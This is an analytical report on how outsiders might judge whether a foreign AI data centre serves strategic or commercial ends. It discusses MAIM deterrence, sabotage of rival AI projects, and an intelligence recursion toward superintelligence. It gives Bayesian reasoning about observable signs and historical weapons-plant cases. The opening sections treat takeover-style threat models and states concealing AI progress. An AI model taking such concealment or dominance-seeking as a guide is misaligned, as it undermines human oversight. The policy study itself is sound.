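# Telling strategic from commercial intent in AI projects by their observable signs

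## The question of what an AI project is for

An AI data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. From outside, an observer sees large windowless halls, cooling equipment, an electrical substation and a fence. The chips inside might be running a chatbot for paying subscribers, training a model that a company hopes to sell next year, sorting satellite images for an air force, or searching another country's software for flaws on behalf of an intelligence agency. All four could happen in the same hall in the same week. A foreign intelligence service that has photographed the site and estimated its power supply knows that the project exists and roughly how large it is, but may still not know why the owners built it.

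A project's purpose is what the people who fund and direct it want it to achieve. The project is strategic if they mainly want to give a state a military, intelligence or geopolitical advantage, with commercial return secondary. It is commercial if they want to earn revenue or raise a company's value. A firm that sells image-recognition software to a defence ministry because the ministry pays well is commercial, even if the software ends up in a targeting system. If a government funds a loss-making laboratory so that its models will be ready in a war, the laboratory is strategic, even if millions of people use its free chatbot.

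Many projects will be mixed, with both strategic and commercial aims, often pursued with the same chips, staff and models. A model that writes good software for a bank can also write it for an army. Suppose three companies each run 100,000 chips. One gives 2 per cent of its computing time to a defence contract, another gives 40 per cent, and the third gives 90 per cent while keeping a small consumer app going. There is no natural point along this range at which a project stops being commercial and becomes strategic. Computing time is also only one possible measure. The 2 per cent contract might bring in half the company's profit, or be the reason the government granted the land and the grid connection. A more searching test is to ask what the owners would have built if no customer had been willing to pay, and what they would have built if no government had taken an interest. For a mixed project,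 the answer to both may be "something smaller", and an outsider then has to judge how far each aim shaped the project.

Six signs are plausible clues that an AI project's intent is strategic rather than commercial. The project may have far more computing capacity than its market could pay for. It may release no products, or few for its size. Its owners may guard it more heavily than companies usually guard trade secrets, for instance by physically separating its network from all outside networks. It may employ people from the armed forces or the intelligence services. It may train its models on specialised data that has few civilian buyers, such as radar returns or intercepted signals. It may also use its AI systems for the engineering and experiments that produce better AI systems, which could give a state a lead that rivals cannot close.

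Each sign can also have a commercial explanation. A company may have no products because it is young, or a rich company may guard its work because it has secrets worth stealing. A sign is useful only to the extent that strategic projects show it more often than commercial ones do. AI may also have low distinguishability, meaning that outsiders cannot easily tell its military use from its civilian use.

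### Why states want to know

A government's response to a foreign AI project depends on whether it believes the project is commercial or strategic. It can respond to a commercial project by subsidising its own firms or buying the product. A strategic project may warrant a military counter-programme, export controls, sanctions or, in the most extreme proposals, sabotage.

The best-known of those proposals is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), set out in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. The name deliberately echoes the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Under MAIM, states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it before it succeeds. The three worry about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every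 intellectual task.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the reasoning. A state with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than others could counter them, and might find a way around nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not rely on its promises. Russia, in the paper's example, would not be reassured by American promises of peaceful use. Rivals would therefore want to disable the project early, and they could do so. Frontier AI development needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres too large and too hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. A state that foresees this has a reason not to seek sole control, or at least to choose slower and less alarming methods.

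The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose, as Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge. Nuclear deterrence works by threatening retaliation after an attack. Under MAIM, the rival acts first, when it judges that a project has become an imminent threat, so much more depends on that judgement being right. Its options range from cyberattacks on training runs to covert damage to power and fibre-optic lines to missile strikes. In his review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney estimates a chance of about 25 per cent that such threats or actions will delay American AI development by at least six months. He multiplies three personal estimates: 70 per cent that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it powerless, 60 per cent that it will then resort to sabotage, and 60 per cent that the United States will back down. These are one researcher's guesses,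 but a one-in-four chance is high enough that it matters seriously whether the underlying intelligence is accurate.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang asked states to develop ways to tell "destabilizing AI projects" from "acceptable use", to lower the risk of striking data centres that only run consumer AI services. This distinction overlaps with the one between strategic and commercial projects but is not the same. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research and development, as opposed to present-day research in which AI assists people. They say most of the leading AI companies plan for one. A company could therefore start the most destabilising activity on their list for ordinary commercial reasons. An army's logistics model, meanwhile, would be strategic by any definition but would threaten nobody's survival.

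States would find it hard to ignore a project's purpose and watch only for the dangerous activity, because that activity has no sharp beginning. Hendrycks and Khoja lean towards this approach, arguing that no state could trust a rival's peaceful intentions anyway. But as Delaney points out, automated research gradually becomes self-accelerating progress, and a government could enlarge its data centres and training runs in steps too small to seem to warrant a response. While the activity remains ambiguous, analysts will rely on what they believe the project is for.

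### Arnold's objection

MAIM works only if the United States and China can observe each other's AI development well enough to know when to intervene. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can. His main complaint is that compute, chips and data centres, which he calls the big three observables, are weak proxies for progress. Spies and satellites can count them, but progress also comes from new algorithms, new model architectures and ways of learning more from less data. He cites R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek developed it with considerably less money and much less infrastructure than leading American models had needed, and senior officials from two American administrations said they were surprised.

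Three further difficulties make the first one worse. Progress may come in bursts too fast for intelligence services to follow. The work may be spread across many companies and sites. Observing it also requires spying, which could raise tensions because an agent who can learn how far a rival has got can probably also steal what the rival has made. Arnold adds that a state that fears sabotage has a strong incentive to spread false information that understates its progress.

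He describes two errors that could follow. In one, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, but Chinese planners are preparing a nationwide cloud-computing service. Washington sabotages the programme and China retaliates. In the other, American agencies fail to notice that Chinese researchers are using a powerful new architecture, and China reaches superintelligence first.

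The errors Arnold describes all concern progress, but only the first is also a mistake about purpose. In that story, the Americans count the chips correctly but misjudge what they are for, and a better satellite would not have helped. In the second story, the agencies misjudge capability. They might know that the project serves the state and still not see how far it has come. DeepSeek belongs with the second story, since people were surprised by how much the company had achieved with so little.

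Guarding against one of these errors also makes the other more likely. Let F be the harm from sabotaging a harmless project and M the harm from leaving a real bid for dominance alone, and assume for simplicity that sabotaging a real bid works and does no harm. A state that wants to minimise its expected loss should then act once the probability of a real bid exceeds F / (F + M). If its leaders think a missed bid is ten times as bad as a mistaken attack, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 per cent, and ten in eleven of the projects that only just reach it are harmless. F is not small, because it includes the war that a mistaken attack might start. Still, leaders who think a missed bid would end their country's independence may accept many false alarms. Arnold fears a spiral in which each side expects the other to reason this way and tries to strike first.

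### The reply

Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of the description. They agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict, but argue that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers. Without MAIM, frightened states would still spy, misjudge and attack, only with less structure. They argue that their measures would reduce the errors: talks about which activities would provoke a response, a graded ladder of interventions that starts low, and in time inspections and other means of verification. On speed, they answer that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves rivals time to react. They also deny that deterrence needs exact thresholds. Nobody has brought down the American power grid, though American generals have only hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical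 infrastructure, without specifying how destructive it would have to be.

This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it is less useful to a government that has to decide what a particular data centre is for. Arnold had already granted that the three proposers knew of the problem. He doubted whether either country could draw the distinction accurately and in time, and that doubt will remain until the verification tools exist. Arnold objects that some of the tools may arrive only after AI has passed the critical thresholds. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states will not hurry to build them without a strong cause, which the threat of sabotage supplies.

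Hendrycks and Khoja argue in their reply that if a rival keeps hardening its data centres and refusing calls for transparency after several rounds of mild interference, other states will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". The evidence is weaker than that, because a company whose data centres foreign agents had just attacked would also harden them to protect its investment, and might refuse inspectors for fear of losing its trade secrets. Refusal would be stronger evidence if the other side had offered a form of inspection that kept those secrets safe.

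The United States and China now have an official forum where such matters could come up. Their dialogue on AI was announced in September 2026, and by late November it had completed one round and scheduled a second for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described its aims in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) as preventing misunderstanding, exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release, and opening a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. None of these aims requires either government to declare what its projects are for.

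### Existence, capability and change

Analysts can know a great deal about an AI project without knowing its purpose. A project that uses large data centres is hard to hide. Its capability depends on its chips, its researchers and their methods, and outsiders can test part of that capability if the model is published. Its purpose depends on the plans of owners and officials, who may disagree. An investor may want a return from the same project in which a ministry wants a weapon and the engineers want an interesting problem. High capability does not imply a strategic aim, since the most advanced project in a country may be a business while a mediocre one belongs to the army.

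A project's purpose can also change without any visible sign. A company can sign or lose a defence contract without moving any chips. A government can take over a commercial model in a crisis, and Arnold's AI Frontiers commentary notes that leading firms in China must assist the state whenever it asks. In the United States, private companies still make many of the key decisions, but Delaney expects Washington to take a more active role if China begins to sabotage American projects. An attack on a mainly commercial data centre could therefore push its owners and their government towards the strategic use that the attacker feared. Analysts need to date any judgement about purpose and revisit it when the owner, the contracts or relations between the states change.

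## How far a visible sign can show intent

An analyst who learns that a foreign data centre runs on an isolated network has to decide how much this changes the probability that the centre is strategic. Probability theory gives an exact answer if the analyst can supply three numbers: the base rate (the share of comparable projects that are strategic), the hit rate (the share of strategic projects that show the sign), and the false-alarm rate (the share of commercial projects that show it).

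### The odds rule

Let S mean that a project is strategic, C that it is commercial, and E that an observer has seen the sign. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of each purpose, given the sign:

P(S | E) = P(E | S) × P(S) / P(E)

P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / P(E)

P(E), the chance that a project of either kind shows the sign, appears in both lines, so dividing the first line by the second removes it:

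P(S | E) / P(C | E) = [P(S) / P(C)] × [P(E | S) / P(E | C)]

The term on the left is the posterior odds, the odds that the project is strategic after the observer has seen the sign. They equal the prior odds (the base rate written as odds) times the likelihood ratio (the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate). This form of the rule allows only two kinds of project, so a mixed project has to count as strategic or commercial according to its main aim.

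Suppose a country has 200 large AI projects, of which 4 are strategic and the rest commercial. A sign appears in 80 per cent of the strategic projects and 20 per cent of the commercial ones, a likelihood ratio of 4. These figures are invented, since no outsider has a list of AI projects with their true purposes. On average, 3.2 strategic projects and 39.2 commercial ones would show the sign, so a project that shows it has about a 7.5 per cent chance of being strategic. That is nearly four times the initial 2 per cent, but more than nine in ten of the projects that show the sign are commercial. The sign's absence also matters a little, because it lowers the chance from 2 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

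If a wave of thefts persuaded ordinary companies to adopt the same precaution, the false-alarm rate might rise from 20 to 60 per cent. About 118 commercial projects would then show the sign, alongside the same 3.2 strategic ones, and the chance that a project with the sign is strategic would fall to about 2.6 per cent. An analyst who kept using the old ratio of 4 would overstate that chance almost threefold, even though nobody had deceived anyone.

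Deception can also make the sign useless by lowering its hit rate. If the false-alarm rate stays at the original 20 per cent but strategic projects suppress the sign until only 20 per cent of them show it, the likelihood ratio is 1. Seeing the sign then leaves the chance that a project is strategic at 2 per cent, the same as before. An analyst who still trusted the old hit rate would be worse off than one who ignored the sign, because they would wrongly find its absence reassuring.

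The base rate matters as much as the sign. If 40 of the 200 projects were strategic instead of 4, the prior odds would be 1 to 4, and the original sign would raise the chance that a project is strategic to 50 per cent. Two intelligence services could therefore agree about every photograph and still reach very different conclusions if one compared the site with all large AI projects in the country and the other only with those on military land. Such a disagreement matters under MAIM because the leaders in the earlier example would act at a probability of about 9 per cent. If they wrongly treated every strategic project as a bid for dominance, a single sign with a ratio of 4.9 would raise a project from 2 per cent to that threshold.

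### Where the ratio comes from

The CIA once sponsored tests of this rule on intelligence problems. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, which the agency released in 1994, Jack Zlotnick describes how he and other analysts judged only the likelihood ratio of each new item of evidence while a computer updated the odds. If they thought a troop deployment was twice as likely before a war as at other times, they entered 2/1. They had to assume each hypothesis was true in turn and ask how likely the evidence would then be. Part of the method's appeal was that some psychologists had found people do this better than they draw conclusions from a whole body of evidence. Zlotnick thought the early results justified more testing, but he did not claim that the method beat ordinary analysis.

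His examples show how easily a ratio can go wrong, partly because it depends on the choice of alternative. When a large country has threatened a small neighbour for weeks and then moves troops to the border, the movement fits a campaign of intimidation almost as well as a coming invasion. The ratio is therefore close to 1, however significant the troops may look in hindsight. The equivalent error with AI is to compare a suspicious project with the average start-up. Many alarming features look ordinary when the project is compared with a commercial one of similar size and wealth, with secrets of similar value.

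Inaccurate reporting also shrinks the ratio. Suppose observers are right nine times in ten about whether a project has the sign, for both kinds of project. In the invented example, they would report the sign at 74 per cent of strategic projects and 26 per cent of commercial ones, and the ratio would drop from 4 to about 2.8. Zlotnick adds that analysts tend to judge a report's accuracy by whether they already believe its conclusion. In 1962, an analyst who thought Moscow would never be foolish enough to ship missiles to Cuba had a reason to doubt the refugees who said they had seen some.

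Some evidence influences the policy that an analyst is trying to infer. In 1962, President Kennedy warned publicly that the United States would take a grave view of strategic missiles in Cuba. He hoped the warning would make their deployment less likely, but a mechanical analyst might raise the odds of deployment, reasoning that Kennedy was more likely to say this if missiles were on their way. Export controls and threats of sabotage raise the same problem for AI. They may change a foreign project's purpose, but they are poor evidence of what that purpose was when they were announced.

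Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, argued in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) that evidence consistent with every hypothesis has no diagnostic value, however solid it is. He compared it to a patient's high temperature, which is good evidence of illness but of little help in deciding which illness it is. Taken literally, this rule is too strict, because evidence is worthless only if it is equally likely under every hypothesis. A troop deployment is consistent with both peace and war, but it may still be twice as likely before a war.

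Heuer built a working method around this idea. In the version set out in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, the analyst draws a grid with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, deletes evidence that does not help to separate the hypotheses, and then tries to disprove each one instead of confirming a favourite. Dhami and colleagues (2019, *Applied Cognitive Psychology*) describe it as one of the techniques that intelligence services adopted to counter bias, and give the misjudgement of Iraq's weapons programmes as an example of what can go wrong. The grid is meant to break the habit of accepting the first hypothesis that looks good enough, which Heuer covers in an earlier chapter of his book, *Strategies for Analytical Judgment*. An analyst who starts from the idea that a data centre is military will find that its size, guards and power supply all fit, but filling in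 the grid would show that they also fit a cloud-computing business.

### Signals and indices

The ratio depends on whether the people being observed can control what outsiders see, as well as on how common a practice is. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis divided the evidence available to a foreign observer into signals and indices. Signals are statements and acts that the sender intends the other side to read and whose meaning both sides understand. A diplomatic note is a signal, and so is a company's announcement that its models are for peaceful use. Honest and dishonest senders can issue the same signal. Indices are traits or acts that observers treat as evidence in themselves, because they believe the link to the real capability or intention is too close for anyone to manipulate easily.

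In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders declared that their growing military aid to Cuba was purely defensive, a signal they could have sent whatever they were shipping. The ships, launch sites and missiles were much harder to misrepresent, and photographs of the missiles settled the question. A photograph of a data centre is weaker evidence of intent, because a data centre, unlike a missile, could serve many purposes.

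Expense alone does not make an act an index of intent. The theory of costly signals in international relations, which the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo summarises in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), holds that an act requiring no sacrifice is not credible evidence, because a state with hostile plans and a state with harmless ones could equally perform it. But a data centre may cost billions of dollars and still not reveal intent, because a company that expects to sell the computing time will spend the money as readily as a ministry that wants a weapon. An act can distinguish the two only if it is much more of a sacrifice, or much less worthwhile, for one than for the other.

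An index also depends on the observer's theory. In Yarhi-Milo's example, an official who believes that governments start wars to distract angry citizens will take social unrest in a rival country as an index of aggression, while a colleague who rejects that theory will not. Analysts can disagree about automated AI research in the same way. One who believes that only a state bent on dominance would pursue it will see a strong index, while one who believes that every leading company wants it for profit will give it a ratio near 1. Indices can also lose their value once the other side learns that observers rely on them, because it then has a reason to spend money on a disguise that was not worthwhile before.

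### Distinguishability and integration

Technologies differ in how many useful indices they offer. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) is the fullest attempt to measure this difference. It argues that two properties of a technology partly explain why states have managed to agree limits on some weapons but not others.

Vaynman and Volpe use four attributes to judge how distinguishable a technology's military and civilian uses are: its physical features, its development process, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly an owner could convert a civilian version to military use. They also judge its integration, the extent to which it runs through the armed forces and the civilian economy, by how widely people use it and how cheaply they can adopt it. When military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, outsiders need a closer look. High integration makes a closer look dangerous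 to the host, because inspectors who come to check one weapon may learn about many other military and commercial systems.

Their dataset covers 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since the industrial revolution. They left out components, supporting equipment and means of production, and checked the list against the texts of arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010. They then rated each technology high or low on both dimensions, splitting its history where the rating changed, which produced 29 cases. They used case studies to see what happened when states tried to negotiate limits.

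Only two cases were easy to distinguish and narrow in use, and both led to agreements. The largest group, sixteen cases, was easy to distinguish but widely used. States often reached agreements on these technologies by relying on their own intelligence or by restricting what inspectors could see. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspections, because heavy guns and armour made a battleship recognisable in the shipyard. Six cases were hard to distinguish but narrow in use, and nuclear technology is the leading example. States accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because these revealed little about the rest of their armed forces. The remaining five, including cyber weapons, recent drones and modern space technology, were hard to distinguish and widely used. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone". It produced only one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention,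 which had serious verification problems.

A technology can move between these groups. In 1962, American intelligence had found the main Soviet space-launch facilities but could not tell the space programme from the missile force, because both used the same boosters and launch sites. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964 after Moscow rejected the inspections that Washington wanted. By 1971, American analysts could tell the two apart, which Vaynman and Volpe attribute more to changes in the Soviet programmes than to better satellites. The Soviet Union had begun to put its military missiles in hardened silos, while space rockets grew larger and still flew from well-known sites with extensive equipment around them. In the 1970s, military and civilian uses of satellites and spacecraft became harder to tell apart, as the same craft became able to repair a satellite or wreck it.

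AI is not one of the 24 technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe predict that it will fall into the dead zone, because any differences between military and civilian systems will lie deep in their code and because armies and economies will use AI almost everywhere. They also briefly rate some of the technologies they left out, to show that including them would have made their theory look better than it deserved. Semiconductors and high-performance computers both score low on distinguishability and high on integration. These ratings are illustrative and lack full case studies, but they cover the hardware that makes up an AI data centre.

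Their account of Germany after the First World War shows how little machinery can reveal about its purpose, even to inspectors on site. The Treaty of Versailles gave Allied inspectors access to German industry, where many of some 7,000 factories could make both military and civilian goods. The inspectors were told to separate general-purpose machines from those intended for war material, and often could not. One firm, Rhein-Metall, was able to produce artillery under the guise of railway work. The inspectors had to keep returning without warning to see what the machines were making. A general-purpose AI chip poses the same difficulty, and its owner can also change its task in seconds.

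Foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, probably lower distinguishability further. A narrow model that classifies sonar echoes has few civilian buyers, so anyone who learns of it can make a fair guess at its purpose. A foundation model that writes software, translates and interprets images has both military and civilian users from the start. On Vaynman and Volpe's attributes, its military and civilian versions use hardware that looks the same and share the long, expensive stage of development. They diverge only during adaptation, which usually needs far less computing. Converting one version into the other may then take only modest extra training, or just new instructions and a connection to different software.

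Deployment may still reveal something about intent, because an army that connects a model to its sensors and weapons has to build those links, train people to use them and fit them into its plans. But much of this happens after training and may happen somewhere else, so it is better evidence about the user than about the data centre that produced the model. Armed forces may also continue to train specialised models where general ones perform badly. Military and civilian AI are hard to tell apart today, but the history of rockets suggests this may not last, since armed forces could develop needs that civilian buyers do not share.

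### How governments have judged intentions

Even a good index is useful only if the people who receive it give it the right weight. Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and interviewed former officials, to find out which evidence governments had used to judge an adversary's long-term political intentions. Her three cases were American views of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency (1977 to 1980) and Reagan's second term (1985 to 1988), and British views of Nazi Germany (1934 to 1939).

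She compared three explanations of how observers infer intentions. The first is that they look at military capabilities, and the second is that they look at costly behaviour, such as invading a country or signing a binding treaty. The third, her own, is selective attention, in which political leaders favour vivid information that fits their existing theories, while intelligence organisations favour the evidence they are expert in collecting. The records fitted selective attention best.

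Leaders have drawn different conclusions about intent from the same events. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Carter concluded that Moscow was expansionist, but his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, regarded the invasion as an aberration with mainly defensive motives. Reagan changed his mind about Soviet aims partly because of substantial Soviet concessions, such as the withdrawal from Afghanistan, and partly because he had met Mikhail Gorbachev and liked him. His defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, saw the same concessions and did not change his mind. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain believed that he could rely on Hitler's word.

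The intelligence organisations judged intentions mostly by counting weapons. In the Carter years, American agencies disagreed about Soviet intentions, but they all based their judgements on Soviet strength, and those that rated Soviet forces lower also thought Soviet aims more moderate. By mid-1988, Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, had fundamentally revised their view of Soviet intentions, but the national intelligence estimates available to Yarhi-Milo showed no such change until mid-1989. The agencies had overestimated Soviet strategic forces and defence spending, which contributed to their overstating Soviet hostility. In Britain, the chiefs of staff calculated in April 1938 that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. The British military attaché in Berlin also reasoned from military readiness, and in November 1938 predicted war for the autumn of 1939.

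This does not mean that leaders read intentions better than analysts do. Yarhi-Milo deliberately did not ask who was right, and Chamberlain's confidence in Hitler is a warning against relying on personal impressions. All three cases involve Western democracies judging non-democratic rivals, and they concern the intentions of whole states, a much larger matter than the purpose of one project. The British chiefs were an imperfect test because the Foreign Office, not the military, was responsible for political intelligence. The study is good evidence that the habit exists, but it does not measure how often the habit leads to mistakes.

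A service that counts AI chips is likely to fall into the same habit. Chips, like missiles, can be counted and tracked from year to year in figures that look precise, while purpose has no obvious unit. If the service has spent ten years learning to estimate computing capacity, its staff will be inclined to answer questions about purpose with estimates of capacity. Analysts who disagree about whether a project is strategic may then in fact be disagreeing about how many chips it has.

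Yarhi-Milo found circular reasoning in some of the American estimates. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet capabilities, then inferred intentions from those capabilities. The same could happen if analysts suspected an AI project of being strategic, added chips to their total for possible hidden sites because of that suspicion, and then cited the larger total as evidence that the project was strategic. Analysts could guard against this by recording directly observed chips separately from those added by assumption, and using only the first figure to judge purpose. A president or prime minister might still disregard the whole estimate because of a good personal impression of the company's head.

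### A rating scale

The six signs need a common scale, even though nobody has the data to calculate their likelihood ratios. Reliability here means how many times more often a sign appears in strategic projects than in comparable commercial ones. The last column of the table uses the invented base rate of 2 per cent to show how much a sign in each class could change an estimate.

| Reliability | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a project with the sign is strategic, starting from 2 per cent |
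|---|---|---|
| Weak | Below 2 | Below about 4 per cent |
| Moderate | 2 to 10 | About 4 to 17 per cent |
| Strong | Above 10 | Above about 17 per cent |

A strong sign can therefore still leave a project more likely commercial than strategic. If the base rate of strategic intent is 2 per cent, a ratio of 49 would make the two equally likely. For features that point towards commercial intent, the same classes apply with the ratio inverted.

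The second rating is the cost of faking, which covers both showing a false sign and suppressing a true one. It is low if statements, paperwork or minor spending would be enough and the project's work could go on as before. It is medium if the project would have to accept substantial expense, months of delay or the loss of useful staff or customers, but could still achieve its main aim. It is high if the project would have to give up a large part of what it exists to obtain, such as computing capacity or revenue. The rating can differ greatly between showing a sign and suppressing it. For example, a state laboratory might easily hide a sign that a private company could not imitate without ruining itself.

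These ratings are editorial judgements, not measurements. Each applies to one sign on its own. Signs that tend to occur together carry some of the same information, so multiplying their ratios would count that information twice. A reader who thinks a rating is too high can put a different ratio into the odds rule and check whether the conclusion still holds.

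## Case reports from chemical, biological and nuclear sites

Governments have long had to judge what foreign factories are for when the same equipment could make medicines, pesticides or weapons. They looked for much the same signs that now draw attention to AI projects: heavy guarding, missing products, military connections and a size that the market did not seem to justify. In several cases the factory's real purpose later became known, so we can check how well the signs worked.

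### The American review of 1993

*Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1993 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, surveys the evidence that might reveal a weapons programme. It treats nuclear, chemical and biological weapons separately because the signs are much clearer for some than for others. The materials for a nuclear bomb have few civilian uses, and making them is expensive and carries a substantial risk of discovery. Most equipment for making chemical weapons also has legitimate uses, but the work requires some distinctive materials and leaves chemical traces.

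The Office of Technology Assessment was least hopeful about biology. Its chapter *Technical Aspects of Biological Weapon Proliferation* concluded that no sign could distinguish weapons work from vaccine work with certainty at the research stage, since both use the same knowledge and laboratory techniques. Clearer signs, such as field tests and troop exercises, come later, and a state may be able to hide those too.

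They thought excessive secrecy might point to offensive intent, but the same chapter gives a reason for caution. The first Bush administration opposed a formal inspection system for biological weapons partly because it feared foreign inspectors might steal the trade secrets of American drug and biotechnology companies. A harmless AI company could refuse inspectors for the same reason.

A plant's products seemed a better sign of its purpose than its equipment. Most microbes that industry grows have no military use, and in 1993 only a few places grew the microbes that do, in small quantities. The advisers noted that biotechnology was still a young industry, so a weapons plant had little legitimate activity to hide among. That was bound to change as the industry grew.

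Staff were a poor clue to a chemical or biological weapons programme, because the chemists and industrial microbiologists it needed were widely available. Nuclear weapons needed a broader mix of skills, and the advisers thought that a few veterans of the Soviet programme could speed up another country's work considerably. On that reasoning, the arrival of one person with rare experience should worry an analyst more than the arrival of a hundred ordinary engineers. For biological programmes, the advisers recommended combining many kinds of evidence, especially information from agents and defectors.

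### Rabta

In late 1988, the Reagan administration publicly accused Libya of building a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, in the desert south-west of Tripoli. Libya called the plant Pharma-150 and said it would make medicines. The Los Angeles Times' *Verification of Gas Plant a Murky Task*, published in January 1989, sets out the American case as officials and industry experts described it.

Anti-aircraft missiles surrounded the Libyan plant. William Burns, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said that if Libya was telling the truth, this was "the most heavily defended pharmaceutical plant in the world". Kyle Olson of the Chemical Manufacturers' Association doubted that it made economic sense for a remote factory to enter an oversupplied world market. People familiar with the plant said it contained machine tools for making artillery shells or gas canisters, and that foreign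 technicians who had worked there had supplied corroborating information.

The suspicion was correct. Libya renounced its chemical and nuclear weapons programmes in December 2003, and a few months later it declared more than 20 tonnes of mustard agent and named Rabta as the production site.

It is less clear how much the missiles revealed about Rabta's purpose. American aircraft had bombed Tripoli and Benghazi in April 1986, so Libya had reason to defend any expensive industrial site. Burns compared Rabta with pharmaceutical plants around the world, most of which were unlikely to be bombed. Libya's other large factories and refineries would have been a fairer comparison. Some of the building features that aroused suspicion, such as very large entrances, reinforced floors and heavy cranes, are apparently normal in a pharmaceutical plant. The machine tools were better evidence, because a drug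 company has no reason to make artillery shells, but only someone who had been inside or had seen the shipping records could know the tools were there.

Some older signs had already lost their value. In the late 1970s, tall ventilation stacks and large air filters helped analysts pick out chemical weapons plants in photographs. By 1989, stricter environmental and safety rules had led ordinary chemical companies to install the same equipment, and government specialists had begun to judge a combination of features instead.

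Libya also reacted to the publicity. American sources told the newspaper that Libya had moved weapons-related equipment out of the plant within days. In March 1990, a fire appeared to have wrecked the site, but American officials came to believe that Libya had staged it. Not every earlier report about Libya had been right. In 1984, West German intelligence had dismissed as false several reports that another site, Abu Khammash, was producing chemical weapons.

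### Al Hakam

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations sent a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons. Iraq told the inspectors that Al Hakam, a complex south-west of Baghdad, made protein for animal feed. When they visited that year, they had doubts, because the site was remote and fenced, its buildings were unusually far apart, and the feed business looked uneconomic. None of this disproved Iraq's account, and the plant kept operating for several years, officially making feed and later a biological pesticide.

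Purchasing records finally undermined Iraq's story. By early 1995, UNSCOM had learned from foreign suppliers that in 1988 Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which microbes multiply. Iraq said its hospitals had needed the material for diagnosis, but they used less than 200 kilograms a year. Iraqi officials could not account for some 17 tonnes.

On 1 July 1995, under pressure over the import figures, Iraq admitted that it had made biological warfare agents at Al Hakam, but denied putting them into weapons. In August, Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted to filling bombs and missile warheads and handed over a large collection of documents. Kamel's defection often gets the credit for exposing the plant, although it came more than a month after the first admission. UNSCOM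 demolished Al Hakam in 1996.

The guarding and isolation at Al Hakam correctly suggested a weapons plant, as they had at Rabta, but after four years they had still not settled the question. The plant's visible civilian work did little to settle it either, because Iraq could easily make feed and pesticide with the equipment it already had. Hiding its purchases would have been much harder, since foreign companies held the sales records and Iraq could not alter them.

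### Al Shifa

On 20 August 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the Al Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan, and killed one person. Thirteen days earlier, al-Qaeda had bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. Marshall (1999), in *US evidence of terror links to blitzed medicine factory was `totally wrong'*, quotes an unnamed American intelligence official who said soon after the strike that the factory produced a chemical unique to the manufacture of VX nerve gas, and that it seemed to belong to Sudan's military-industrial complex, to which Osama bin Laden had given money. American intelligence had seen no commercial products on sale from the factory, which had a secured perimeter and military patrols.

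The claim that the factory had no products failed almost at once. Reporters reached the ruins within hours, and CBS News' *Sudan Plant* describes thousands of bottles and pill packets there. American intelligence officials replied that the factory might have made real medicines as a cover. That was possible, but they had just cited the lack of products as a reason for suspicion, and neither finding is evidence of a weapons plant if both are consistent with one.

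The CIA had known that Al Shifa made pharmaceuticals, according to Daniel Benjamin and Steven Simon, who were on the National Security Council staff at the time and defended the strike in The New York Review of Books in 2001. Cabinet officials and the national security adviser, Samuel Berger, never received that information, so the failure was partly one of communication inside the government.

The evidence that the factory was guarded was also doubtful. Nine days after the strike, the CBS Evening News' *Exploded Satellite Was To Track Osama Bin Laden* (1998) relayed a New York Times report that the factory was apparently not a highly secret site. Investigators from Kroll Associates, a private firm working for the owner's lawyers, later concluded that soldiers had not patrolled it and that it lacked the facilities to produce any chemicals. United Nations weapons inspectors had been suspicious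 of a different site in Khartoum, which the Los Angeles Times (1998) describes as smaller and more heavily guarded, so an analyst who relied on guarding alone would have looked there first.

The official was out of date or wrong about who owned the factory. Salah Idris, a Saudi businessman, had bought it earlier in 1998. American officials then told reporters that Idris was bin Laden's agent, but Marshall points out that they had apparently gathered their evidence for this after the attack, so it cannot have contributed to the decision to attack. Kroll found no contact between the two men, although a previous part-owner of the factory had once done business with bin Laden.

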